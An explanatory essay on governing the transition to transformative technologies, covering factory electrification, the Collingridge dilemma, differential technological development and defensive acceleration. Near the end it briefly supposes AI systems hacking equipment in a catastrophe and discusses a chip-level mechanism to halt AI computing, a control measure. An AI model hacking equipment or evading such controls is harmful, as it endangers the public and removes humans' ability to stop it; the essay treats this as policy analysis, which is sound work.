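# Governing the transition to transformative technologies: order, speed and differential technological development

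## The period between a technology's arrival and its full effects

A transformative technology is a technology, or a cluster of technologies, that can change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Steam power and electricity are the usual historical examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the most debated current candidate. The transition period is the years or decades between such a technology's first working version and its full effects on society. During this period, firms and households find out what the technology is good for, governments decide what to permit, and other technologies arrive that may make it safer or more dangerous. The dispute over how to govern the transition period is largely about which technologies should come first and how fast each should advance.

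A technology's invention, diffusion and social consequences happen at different times. Invention produces the first working form, and diffusion spreads it from the first users to everyone else. The social consequences, in productivity, wages, health or war, follow once enough people use the technology and have rearranged their work around it, which can take longer than diffusion. Even a known invention may go unused. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gives the example of long-range semaphore, which was neglected for a long time before anyone put the effort in.

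### Electric motors in American factories

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David (1990) answered with a comparison to electricity. Edison and Swan invented the carbon-filament lamp in 1879, and New York and London had central generating stations by 1881. In 1899, electric light had reached only 3 percent of American homes (8 percent of urban ones), and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories (David 1990, cited for the factory figure in Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). In 1900 the lamp was about as old as Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor were when David wrote, and an observer could have made Solow's complaint about dynamos.

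Before factories had electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand within reach of the shaft. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* divides the switch to electric motors, between 1880 and 1930, into three stages. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Then they split the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor (group drive). Finally, they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor (unit drive).

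The early stages saved some energy, but *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1983 estimate that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Unit drive let owners arrange machines on a single floor in the order of the work, so that material moved through the plant without doubling back. This could save a good deal, because handling materials had accounted for more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter, and a crew could alter one department without stopping the others.

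David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, date the productivity gains from electrification to the 1920s. For about three decades before then, American manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than its inputs of labour and capital. From 1919 to 1929 the difference was more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent.

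According to David, owners had waited because scrapping a serviceable mill built around water or steam did not pay. Engineers and architects also had to work out new layouts for many kinds of factory in many places, and few of them had the experience at first. David and Wright also point to the price of power, which fell substantially in real terms only after 1914 to 1917, as regional utilities with large central stations replaced generators in individual plants.

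Aggregate figures cannot show whether electricity raised productivity or whether productive firms bought motors first. Damron used factory-level reports from North Carolina for 1905 to 1926, which cover 714 cotton mills. Over that period, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent, while the share using steam fell from 82 to 17 percent. Tracking the same mills over time, he found that those that electrified raised output and productivity relative to those that did not. Extra capital and energy explained little of the rise in output per worker, and the mills had not moved to better products or taken up night shifts. This fits the emphasis on reorganised production, but the support is indirect because it comes from ruling out other explanations. His evidence on delay is more direct. Steam-powered factories switched more readily than water-powered ones, which suggests that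 sunk investment slowed adoption. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and sole owners, probably because they could raise the money. Being near a hydropower plant helped only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid did not yet reach further.

Studies that Damron cites attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to electrification. Even without electrification, employers had a strong reason to reorganise work, because labour had become more expensive. Mass immigration from Europe, above a million people a year before 1914, had ended, and David and Wright report that hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier.

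The delay was real, but its length depended on the age of existing factories, access to finance and the reach of power lines, so forty years is not a forecast for any other technology. Pethokoukis drew the parallel with AI in January 2023, and whether it holds depends on measured adoption since then. The delay also concerns productive use, and someone who wants to do damage with a new technology does not have to rebuild a factory first.

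### The Collingridge dilemma

A slow transition should help governments by giving them time to watch a technology's effects, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that waiting also makes the technology harder to control. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then people have adjusted their habits to the technology, and firms have invested in it. Sunk investment protects a harmful technology in the same way that it kept the old shafts turning in American mills long after a better arrangement existed.

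Collingridge studied the motor car, among other cases. In a House of Lords debate on motor traffic in July 1908, one speaker described the dust that cars threw over roadside cottages, particularly on Sunday afternoons (Hansard, 1908). He cited a Royal Commission that had proposed changing the structure of the car, treating the roads or regulating speed. People could see the dust, but exhaust pollution took much longer to become a target of regulation, and millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

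That last example comes from *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that examines the dilemma using some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It concludes that the dilemma is real and widespread but less disabling than its starkest version implies. A new technology often does harm through an old mechanism. An unfamiliar industrial process, for example, may emit a familiar pollutant, and chemists already know where that pollutant goes. Nuclear reactors and airliners are harder to analyse in advance, but they are run by a limited number of competent operators, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, with risks that depend on how people and governments react, and with diffuse capabilities that nobody can define well. Software and laboratory know-how seem closer to diffuse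 capabilities than to reactors. Regulating late also works only if the damage builds gradually and the first serious harm is reversible.

Collingridge still saw hope for controlling technology, through decisions that people could correct rather than through better forecasts. He wanted to keep several technical options open, use designs that tolerate error, and build many small units instead of a few huge ones that tie up capital. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work.

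### The technological completion conjecture

A government may be unable to escape the dilemma by permanently preventing a dangerous technology. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research and development effectively stop, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Leaving one line of work unfunded only delays it, because instruments and general understanding keep improving until the work takes very little effort to complete. Sandberg points to Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, most of which had been built by 1991.

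If the conjecture is right, a ban or a funding cut can delay a capability but not prevent it. The conjecture leaves open when the capability arrives, what else exists by then, and who has it. A vaccine that is ready before somebody engineers a pathogen does far more good than one that arrives ten years after the pathogen. Sandberg argues that early technologies shape the standards, regulations and public attitudes that later ones face, so the first holders matter too. Bostrom adds that laws, individual choices and chance affect the outcome, and that having a capability does not mean using it.

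Sandberg thinks the objection that not everything possible gets built misses the point, because the conjecture is about whether an advanced civilisation, or some small group within it, could get a given capability if it wanted to. He accepts that the objection is literally true. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, and resources are finite, so there must be some fairly simple machines that nobody will ever make. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the restriction has held simply because demand is very low. A capability that many people want would be a harder test of whether restrictions can hold.

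Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or an important capability might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do. Neither is easy to rule out. Sandberg's supporting examples are ideas that somebody eventually realised, and we would expect to remember such ideas whether or not the conjecture is true. Because the conjecture has no deadline, no finite stretch of history could refute it. Policy can rest on the weaker claim that a dangerous capability will probably arrive if it is cheap, somebody wants it and research continues. The conjecture also treats a century's delay as unimportant, though that may be all a government hopes to achieve.

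### Time, attack and lone actors

Whether delay helps depends on the kind of risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* between state risk and step risk. State risk accumulates with each year spent in a vulnerable condition, such as the risk of nuclear war while nuclear arsenals exist. If the chance of catastrophe in any one year is *r*, the chance of at least one over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*. At an illustrative 0.1 percent a year, that is about 5 percent over fifty years and 9.5 percent over a hundred. Step risk arises once, during a particular transition, however long the transition takes. The standard example is the creation of the first AI system far more capable than any human. Delay therefore adds to state risk, and it lowers step risk only if people use the time to prepare.

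Risk also depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to cause harm with the available technology compared with preventing it. The idea of deliberately shifting this balance is very old. In China's Warring States era, the followers of Mo Zi developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare. Sandberg writes that they did so to make aggression impractical. The balance also depends partly on physics. A nuclear weapon requires rare material and expensive refining plants, which few groups other than states can obtain. Nobody could have been sure of this before doing the experiments, and if household ingredients had been enough, civilisation might well not have survived the discovery.

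The risk of a harmful decision rises with the number of actors who can make it, even when none of them means harm. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse: when any one actor can act alone, the most optimistic one decides. Suppose that twenty laboratories could each publish a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, and that publication would be a mistake. If each judges honestly and independently, with a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single laboratory. Laboratories can lower this risk by sharing their assessments and agreeing to follow a common judgement, but only if all of them take part. For the same reason, Sandberg doubts that bans can hold back deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, since a large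 enough population always contains outliers.

### Five views and four questions

One school wants to change the order in which technologies arrive by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it, a policy called differential technological development. Advocates of defence first would focus on building protection and mostly leave the pace of other work alone. Those who want faster progress overall argue that growth and knowledge shorten the time humanity spends in dangerous conditions, and that delay also harms people. Others would slow only the most dangerous developments, where a mistake could be irreversible. The adaptation school expects technologies to spread slowly enough for institutions to respond to harms as they appear, and would spend on resilience.

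These views differ on whether anyone can change the order or pace of technological development, given rivalry between firms and between states. They also differ on whether people can recognise protective technologies before their uses are clear, as a policy of favouring them requires. They differ on whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk, since it shortens the period of exposure but leaves less time to prepare. And they make different assumptions about how much time defenders and institutions have between a capability's first appearance and the point when almost anyone can use it.

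## The case for changing the order in which technologies arrive

Advocates of differential technological development want protections against a dangerous technology to be in place before it arrives, even if it is bound to arrive eventually. Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002 and has restated it twice. A group of researchers, most of them at Oxford, has since developed it into a framework for governments and research funders.

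### Bostrom's principle from 2002 to 2019

Bostrom came to the idea because he doubted that bans could hold. In *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, he judged it probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and a technology that needs neither rare materials nor large factories is easy to hide. He thought imperfect regulation might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could kill everyone if the banned technology were a microscopic robot that copies itself in the wild.

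He thought people could still affect how fast each technology develops, and possibly the sequence, so he proposed delaying the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while holding back biological weapons and the means of spreading them. He counted research that helps attack and defence equally as neutral, unless responsible countries did it, extending their lead over potential enemies. Rival governments would presumably disagree about which countries are responsible.

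Bostrom's hardest case was nanotechnology. In it, a laboratory has built an assembler, a device that can build a wide range of structures with atomic precision, and destructive self-copying machines are much easier to build than a defence against them. Other laboratories will soon catch up, because most of the research is public. Bostrom would have states restrict the uses of assemblers, under thorough monitoring, until they had deployed reliable countermeasures. States that refused to join would face persuasion, then pressure and, if nothing else worked, force. The restriction would have to be almost completely effective, which he calls exceedingly difficult in the same paper, but it would only have to last until the defence was ready.

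In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) says he thinks Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly. He points out that a lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar, and that a partial ban can be one part of a policy of delay.

Bostrom reworded the principle of differential technological development in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in Betz's map of the book's main arguments, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). The 2002 version called for slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies. The 2014 version replaced this with "development", which more clearly includes research. It also singles out technologies that raise existential risk, and it values protection against natural hazards as well as against other technologies.

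Bostrom kept the 2014 wording in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) but applied it to smaller disasters. The paper covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He also describes the aim as slowing progress towards risk-increasing technologies relative to progress in protective ones. A funder can do this by speeding up protective technologies, without delaying any others.

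The 2019 paper also explains why timing matters even to a technological determinist. If protection cannot arrive before the threat, a shorter gap between the two makes it more likely that other countermeasures, or luck, will keep people safe in the meantime. Timing also determines what kind of society receives an invention. If civilisation is gradually getting better at handling dangerous discoveries, it is better for the worst of them to come later.

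Changing the order in which technologies arrive requires some advance knowledge of which ones are dangerous. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. He concedes that differential technological development makes no sense if the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so he gives the balls textures that hint at their colour. He also joins some balls with elastic bands, so that drawing one pulls out others, and has many people drawing from the urn in pursuit of money and fame.

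He therefore tells researchers not to work on laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. A cheaper or more compact process would remove one of the main barriers to making a bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He gives the same advice about bioweapons and any form of climate engineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate. He suggests thinking twice about DNA synthesis machines, since they could make dangerous work easier, but would put more effort into monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

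### A worked example with two technologies

A hypothetical example shows how the order of arrival affects risk. A dangerous technology arrives in year 10, and a defence that ends the danger completely arrives in year 15. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent in each year between, the total risk over a gap of *g* years is 1 − 0.98^*g*.

| Policy | Danger arrives (year) | Defence arrives (year) | Gap (years) | Total risk |
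|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10 | 15 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Delay the danger by two years and advance the defence by two | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Slow both, so that each takes half as long again | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 14.1% |
| Speed both up, to one and a half times the pace | 6.7 | 10 | 3.3 | 6.5% |

Delaying the dangerous technology by two years and bringing the defensive one forward by two years reduces the risk more than speeding up everything by half. Slowing everything increases the risk, because it lengthens the gap between the two. In this model, delaying the danger by a year reduces the risk exactly as much as getting the defence a year earlier. A two-year shift in either one alone gives a risk of 5.9 percent, so a government could choose whichever was cheaper or easier to enforce.

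The results for general slowing and general acceleration assume that risk accumulates with calendar time. That is reasonable if the danger is, for example, that somebody malicious will eventually use a weapon that already exists. But if the danger comes from accidents in experiments, and the same number of experiments takes place between the two arrivals however fast everything moves, the total risk stays at 9.6 percent. Reordering still lowers the risk in this case, because fewer experiments are run without a defence. General acceleration can increase the risk if defences do not speed up with everything else. If clinical trials keep a vaccine from arriving before year 15 while the pathogen arrives in year 6.7, the gap grows to 8.3 years and the risk to 15.5 percent.

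The example also assumes a perfect defence. If the defence only halves the yearly chance, to 1 percent, the total risk by year 60 is 42.5 percent without intervention and 38.9 percent with the two-year shifts. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom accepts that changing the order is not a solution by itself where destruction keeps its advantage for a long time. For such cases he turns to much more effective policing within states and much stronger governance between them.

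### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

In 2002 Bostrom applied the principle to two technologies that did not exist yet. He wanted superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human's, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

*Existential Risks* argues that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. Humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, so the paper holds that meeting them early adds little risk. Having superintelligence early would also reduce other risks. It could advise on policy and would greatly speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between the first dangerous self-copying machines and an adequate defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception the paper allows is that nanotechnology might have to come first if it matters that superintelligence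 comes from uploading (copying human minds into computers), because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

The weak point is the claim that superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it comes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each technology carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by itself, and that superintelligence would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2 percent. The total risk is then 11.8 percent if superintelligence comes first and 19 percent if nanotechnology does. But if the extra years before superintelligence would let researchers learn how to control it, cutting its risk to 2 percent as well, the total is 11.8 percent in either order. The better order depends on which risk falls more when its technology comes second. In 2002 Bostrom considered how superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology, but not how a delay might make superintelligence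 safer.

Nielsen doubts the other half of the argument, which is that a faster route to nanotechnology would shorten the dangerous period. He thinks superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. He also suspects that few people today would consider building superintelligence a protective measure. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI, and by 2024 the reverse was true, so he wonders how much such judgements depend on which danger is most discussed. Even so, he now finds it plausible that humanity may need superintelligence to develop its defences.

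A more cautious version of the argument still holds. Sandberg describes the transition to powerful AI as risky and the present vulnerable condition as a continuing risk, which is a reason to proceed carefully but without long delay. He adds that even a superintelligence may be unable to handle some dangers, and that its existence may create new ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, gives another reason for caution. AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring very rapid technological development, and the paper rejects the common view that an AI with the right goals would then solve every other problem. If the paper is right, the order of technologies will still matter after superintelligence arrives, and there will be less time to decide it.

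By 2014 Bostrom's own discussion included arguments for and against slowing superintelligence. Betz sets out the case for slowing it, which follows directly from the principle if superintelligence is an existential risk. Against this he sets the argument that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that begins early takes longer to succeed because the enabling technologies are still weak, so starting early gives society more time for serious preparation. This holds only if little useful preparation happens beforehand.

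Betz finds the same division over cognitive enhancement, or making people more intelligent. It is one possible path to superintelligence, so the principle seems to require slowing it. But more intelligent people might also be better at working out how to control superintelligent machines, so the principle also seems to require speeding it up. In cases like this, people who all accept the principle can still disagree about the policy, because they disagree about which effect is larger.

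Bostrom had been more confident in his 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He listed intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance as technologies that reduce a wide range of risks, and saw a strong initial case for pursuing all three as vigorously as possible. He included surveillance because it helps governments enforce necessary rules, and he had just argued that bans are weak partly because surveillance is lacking. In a footnote he admitted that dictators could use it too, and recommended the two-way transparency advocated by the writer David Brin, in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and their disagreement suggests how hard it can be to classify a technology as protective.

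### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

In his statements, Bostrom says little about how one technology protects people from another. Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues distinguish three ways in *Differential technology development* (2022). Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies lower its risk without changing it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk.

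Sandberg's chapter, which builds partly on that paper, gives examples. One safety technology is the permissive action link, a coded lock that began to reduce the risk of somebody misusing a nuclear weapon in the 1960s. But many in the military resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to rows of zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often achieve little when engineers add them late.

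For defensive technology he gives the seat belt and the airbag, which make cars less dangerous without changing how they work. An airbag could equally be called a modification of the car, so the line between defensive and safety technology is not sharp. Quantum-resistant encryption is a clearer example. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use. The US National Security Agency, Google and others foresee this, so they are working on encryption that would withstand such a computer. They hope to have it in place before quantum computers become powerful enough.

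Clean energy is the standard example of a substitute. It provides electricity without the emissions of fossil fuels, and Sandbrink and colleagues generalised from it. Fossil fuels had spread across the world long before cheap alternatives existed, and in the first version of their paper Sandbrink and colleagues therefore claimed that the approach can still be useful late in a harmful technology's diffusion. This partly answers Collingridge, who argued that a technology becomes hard to control once people depend on it. With a substitute, nobody has to redesign the old technology or give up what it provides, but the substitute has to be good enough for people to switch, and the damage in the meantime has to be bearable.

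The approach requires that people can foresee or identify what a technology will do and can change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues find only that both are sometimes possible, and they made their proposal more modest when they revised it. The October 2022 version offered a "responsible innovation principle". By December 2023 this had become "one lens" for generating options, which governments would then weigh against wider considerations. The revised summary also mentions halting risk-increasing technologies, whereas the first mentioned only delaying them.

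Sandberg thinks the order can change because much of it is accidental. Some sequences are fixed. Nobody could build a telescope before clear glass, for example. But many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, so the order in which they arrive isn't set in advance. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Had they come earlier, he argues, they would have prevented the epidemics that European contact brought to the Americas.

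Sandberg notes, however, that Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox in 1549, and that the practice may be centuries older. People in another part of the world therefore went without an early form of protection that already existed. Protection comes first in a useful sense only if it has reached the people at risk, which depends on diffusion as well as invention. Sandberg therefore wants protective technologies to be simple and easy to spread.

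The unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage when the project is protective, because only one actor needs to judge correctly. Suppose twenty funders could each pay for a useful vaccine, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of turning it down. The chance that at least one accepts is still 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99 percent. Sandberg therefore values having many different evaluators.

Having diverse funders helps only if one of them can pay for the whole project and the technology works without everybody's cooperation. A single foundation could pay for a better lock for nuclear weapons, but it could not make an army use it. Diversity also makes it more likely that somebody will finance a dangerous project that funders mistake for a protective one.

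This is one reason Sandberg puts more weight on acceleration than on delay. He also expects acceleration to be easier politically, since researchers resist losing money and welcome new grants. Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration starts from a similar preference. In biotechnology, Sandberg would fund vaccines that work against whole classes of pathogens, including the modified viruses that some laboratories create for research. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA already check orders against lists of known pathogens, and he wants research into screening that can also catch unlisted ones.

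In AI, the equivalent is to advance safety methods faster than methods of making systems more capable. In *Preparing for Launch*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, applies differential technological development, among other ideas, to AI policy and describes its task as finding the right sequence of technologies. The institute worries that once powerful AI is cheap and widely available, too few projects will use it to build technologies that favour defence.

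### Putting wisdom and coordination ahead of power

Advances outside technology can also make a dangerous technology safer. A treaty may depend on a better theory of bargaining, and a safe AI system may depend on a clearer account of what its makers want from it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon therefore proposed differential intellectual progress in 2012, a policy of prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it. Differential technological development is a special case of this policy.

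According to a post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk, they argued that a good outcome from superintelligent AI depends partly on solving certain problems in decision theory and the theory of value before anyone creates such a system. Progress on the scientific and philosophical problems of AI safety should therefore outpace progress in AI capability. Decision theory and the theory of value are not devices, so a policy limited to inventions might leave both out.

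Brian Tomasik took the idea further and tentatively suggested advancing the social sciences and a cosmopolitan concern for people everywhere relative to technology as a whole. He argues, with caveats, that technology on average increases risk. Bostrom's principle ranks technologies against one another, so it doesn't cover the possibility that technology as a whole is moving too fast for the societies that use it. Tomasik quotes Isaac Asimov's complaint that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom".

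Convergence Analysis proposes a still wider category, differential progress, which covers any lasting change that affects risk. A country may adopt democracy, for instance, without anyone having a new idea. Differential technological development is then one part of differential intellectual progress, which is one part of differential progress. The scheme assumes that Bostrom means technology in a narrow sense. That fits his 2002 paper, which lists peace and international cooperation as developments outside technology, but not *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues also see merit in a definition that includes institutional design, but they kept the established name so that their paper would fit the existing literature on responsible innovation.

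The broader the category, the harder it is to say which developments reduce risk and which increase it. The Convergence Analysis post lists economic growth as both possibly risk-reducing and possibly risk-increasing, because its effect on risk is disputed. A policy that lowers risk is also not necessarily good. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a technology that carries a minute risk and would greatly improve the lives of people now alive. Delaying it would count as differential progress but could still be a mistake.

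The broad version is also harder to act on with limited money. Bostrom thought peace and democratic traditions would be beneficial in almost every scenario, but he doubted that a small donor could do much for them. In 2002 he estimated that a million dollars could greatly increase the amount of research on existential risks, while the same amount spent on world peace would have almost no effect.

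## The case for building defences first

Holding back a dangerous technology requires agreement among the people who could develop it, and a way to stop those who refuse. Building protection doesn't require such agreement, only money, skill and somebody willing to start. A donor who can do little for world peace, for example, can still pay for a vaccine or a better air filter. Advocates of building defences first would therefore make protection the main policy, which goes further than Sandberg, who prefers acceleration to delay.

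### Defensive acceleration

The best-known version of this argument comes from Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He set it out in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* and answered critics in *d/acc* (2025). "D/acc" is short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin agrees with those who want faster progress that delay does great harm. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that the two world wars look like brief dips on a chart of it. But he does not expect the pursuit of profit to produce the right technologies by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because governments and companies deliberately funded the research.

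Buterin divides defence into four domains. Physical defence includes missile interceptors and infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. He thinks people undervalue such infrastructure, because he expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the initial blast and radiation. Biological defence covers vaccines, tests, air filtration and early detection of outbreaks. Cyber defence deals with attacks where people can easily agree on who the attacker is, such as somebody breaking into an account, while information defence deals with cases where they often disagree, such as which claims are false or which investments are frauds. For information defence, he likes tools such as Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

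Buterin illustrates biological defence with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that can detect the new virus after a software update. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over within two months. No single measure has to be very effective, because the effects multiply. Suppose that each infected person would otherwise infect three others, that filtration halves this number, and that 60 percent of people take precautions that cut their own transmission by 60 percent. The number falls to 3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 0.96, so the outbreak shrinks without a lockdown. If the virus were twice as contagious, the number would be 1.92 and the outbreak would still grow.

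Buterin also wants defences that do not hand more power to a central authority. Without easy defence, he argues, people live with constant danger until somebody offers to protect them and stays in charge for good. Switzerland's mountains helped it remain free and democratic, while the open Eurasian steppe favoured conquerors. Central authorities can also cause the danger. *d/acc* says, for example, that government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

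Buterin's claim that building is less coercive than restricting rests partly on an experiment with Gitcoin Grants, which lets members of the Ethereum community direct money to projects they value. He proposed letting them also pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and many of them hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups are much better at rewarding good things than at punishing bad ones, and that this is why even democratic organisations often leave punishment to a central board. This is a plausible reason to expect restriction to concentrate power, but one dispute in an online community is weak evidence.

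Decentralised defences are also hard to pay for. A company can't easily make money from a vaccine that anyone may copy, and Buterin reports that the leading projects in most of the areas he discusses are proprietary. He has worked on ways to fund open alternatives, including deep funding, in which human jurors compare a small random sample of projects two at a time and AI models compete to fill in the remaining comparisons. The models that best match the jurors' judgements have the most influence on how the money is divided. On the commercial side, Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, opened a programme for defensive technologies that paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000, according to 80,000 Hours.

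### One gap is enough

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that defensive acceleration would have to quickly block every weapon of mass destruction, because an attacker needs only one undefended route. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Biological weapons are their main example of a technology that seems much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Defenders cannot always rely on deterrence instead, because a threat of retaliation means little to a suicide terrorist.

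The importance of this objection depends on how uneven the defences are. Suppose that three of Buterin's domains each have a 95 percent chance of holding and that biological defence has only a 50 percent chance. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95³ × 0.5, or about 43 percent. Raising the three strong domains to 99 percent each would lift this to only 49 percent, whereas raising biological defence to 75 percent would lift it to 64 percent. The objection is a good reason not to rely on defence alone and to spend first on the weakest domain.

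Barnett and Scher concede that defensive acceleration may avert some risks. They also think strict controls on the supply of dangerous technologies would make it more workable, but these would need much more government involvement. They mention monitoring DNA synthesis, which could reduce some biological risks at little cost. In the domain where defence is weakest, a defence-first policy would probably need some of the compulsion its advocates hoped to avoid.

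Buterin found a related criticism from AI safety researchers the most compelling. They argued that defenders might be ready if strong AI were half a century away, but not if human-level AI arrived in three years and superintelligence three years later. In reply, Buterin considered which restrictions he would support if the risk was high and time was short. He distrusts rules that fit only present technology, such as SB 1047, a Californian bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

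Buterin would start by making users, and the companies that develop or sell AI systems, legally liable for the damage they cause. He would consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks and uses in a catastrophe, to give laboratories and data centres a financial reason to secure their equipment.

If liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Manufacturers would build a secure component into industrial AI chips but not consumer ones. Each chip would run only if it received weekly signatures from all three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work on every chip, so nobody could keep one army's data centre running while the others stopped.

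Requiring all three signatures prevents any one body from authorising AI alone, but it also gives each of them a veto and makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body had a 0.1 percent chance of missing any given week, through a cyberattack for example, the world's AI chips would stop by mistake in about one year out of seven. Buterin accepts that the limit is an imperfect stopgap, because within about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer does now, and defenders would have to finish their work before then.

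### Bringing particular AI applications forward

AI could also speed up defensive work. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a Forethought paper, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) propose accelerating particular applications of AI instead of waiting for the market to supply them. They favour three kinds. The first, which includes forecasting systems and reliable fact-checkers, would improve judgement. The second would help people coordinate, and includes tools that search for agreements every side prefers or inspect weapons sites without leaking what they see. The third would address specific risks by screening for dangerous pathogens, strengthening computer security or automating AI safety research.

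Developers can build a protective AI application sooner by preparing the data it will need. Somebody planning an assistant that helps officials avoid serious mistakes could start collecting examples of identified errors now. Scientists could save the working notes and conversations they usually discard, so that future systems can learn from the research process as well as the finished papers. A good test of performance also helps, because developers can train a system quickly once a computer can score its answers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer tests that reward the protective skill without improving much else.

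Engineers can also get more out of an existing model with scaffolding, software that organises how the model works through a task. The next generation of models may make the scaffolding obsolete, but building it could still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical few months. As AI systems take over more research, the people who allocate computing power will increasingly decide which fields advance, so the authors want them to commit some of it to protective work. An application may also be ready before anybody is willing to use it. A clearer interface, better privacy or an organisation that people already trust may then speed up adoption more than a better model would.

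Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that someone trying to speed up an important application might gain only weeks or a few months if it is among the most profitable, but many months or even years if there is little commercial incentive to build it. They do not expect gains of decades, since companies will eventually build most things that customers want. Small gains matter because AI is changing quickly. A few months could decide whether a tool that screens for dangerous pathogens is ready before AI systems can help to design them. Delay can also make defences weaker. If the capability of AI systems doubled every six months, a protective tool built on year-old models would have a quarter of the capability available to an attacker with the newest ones.

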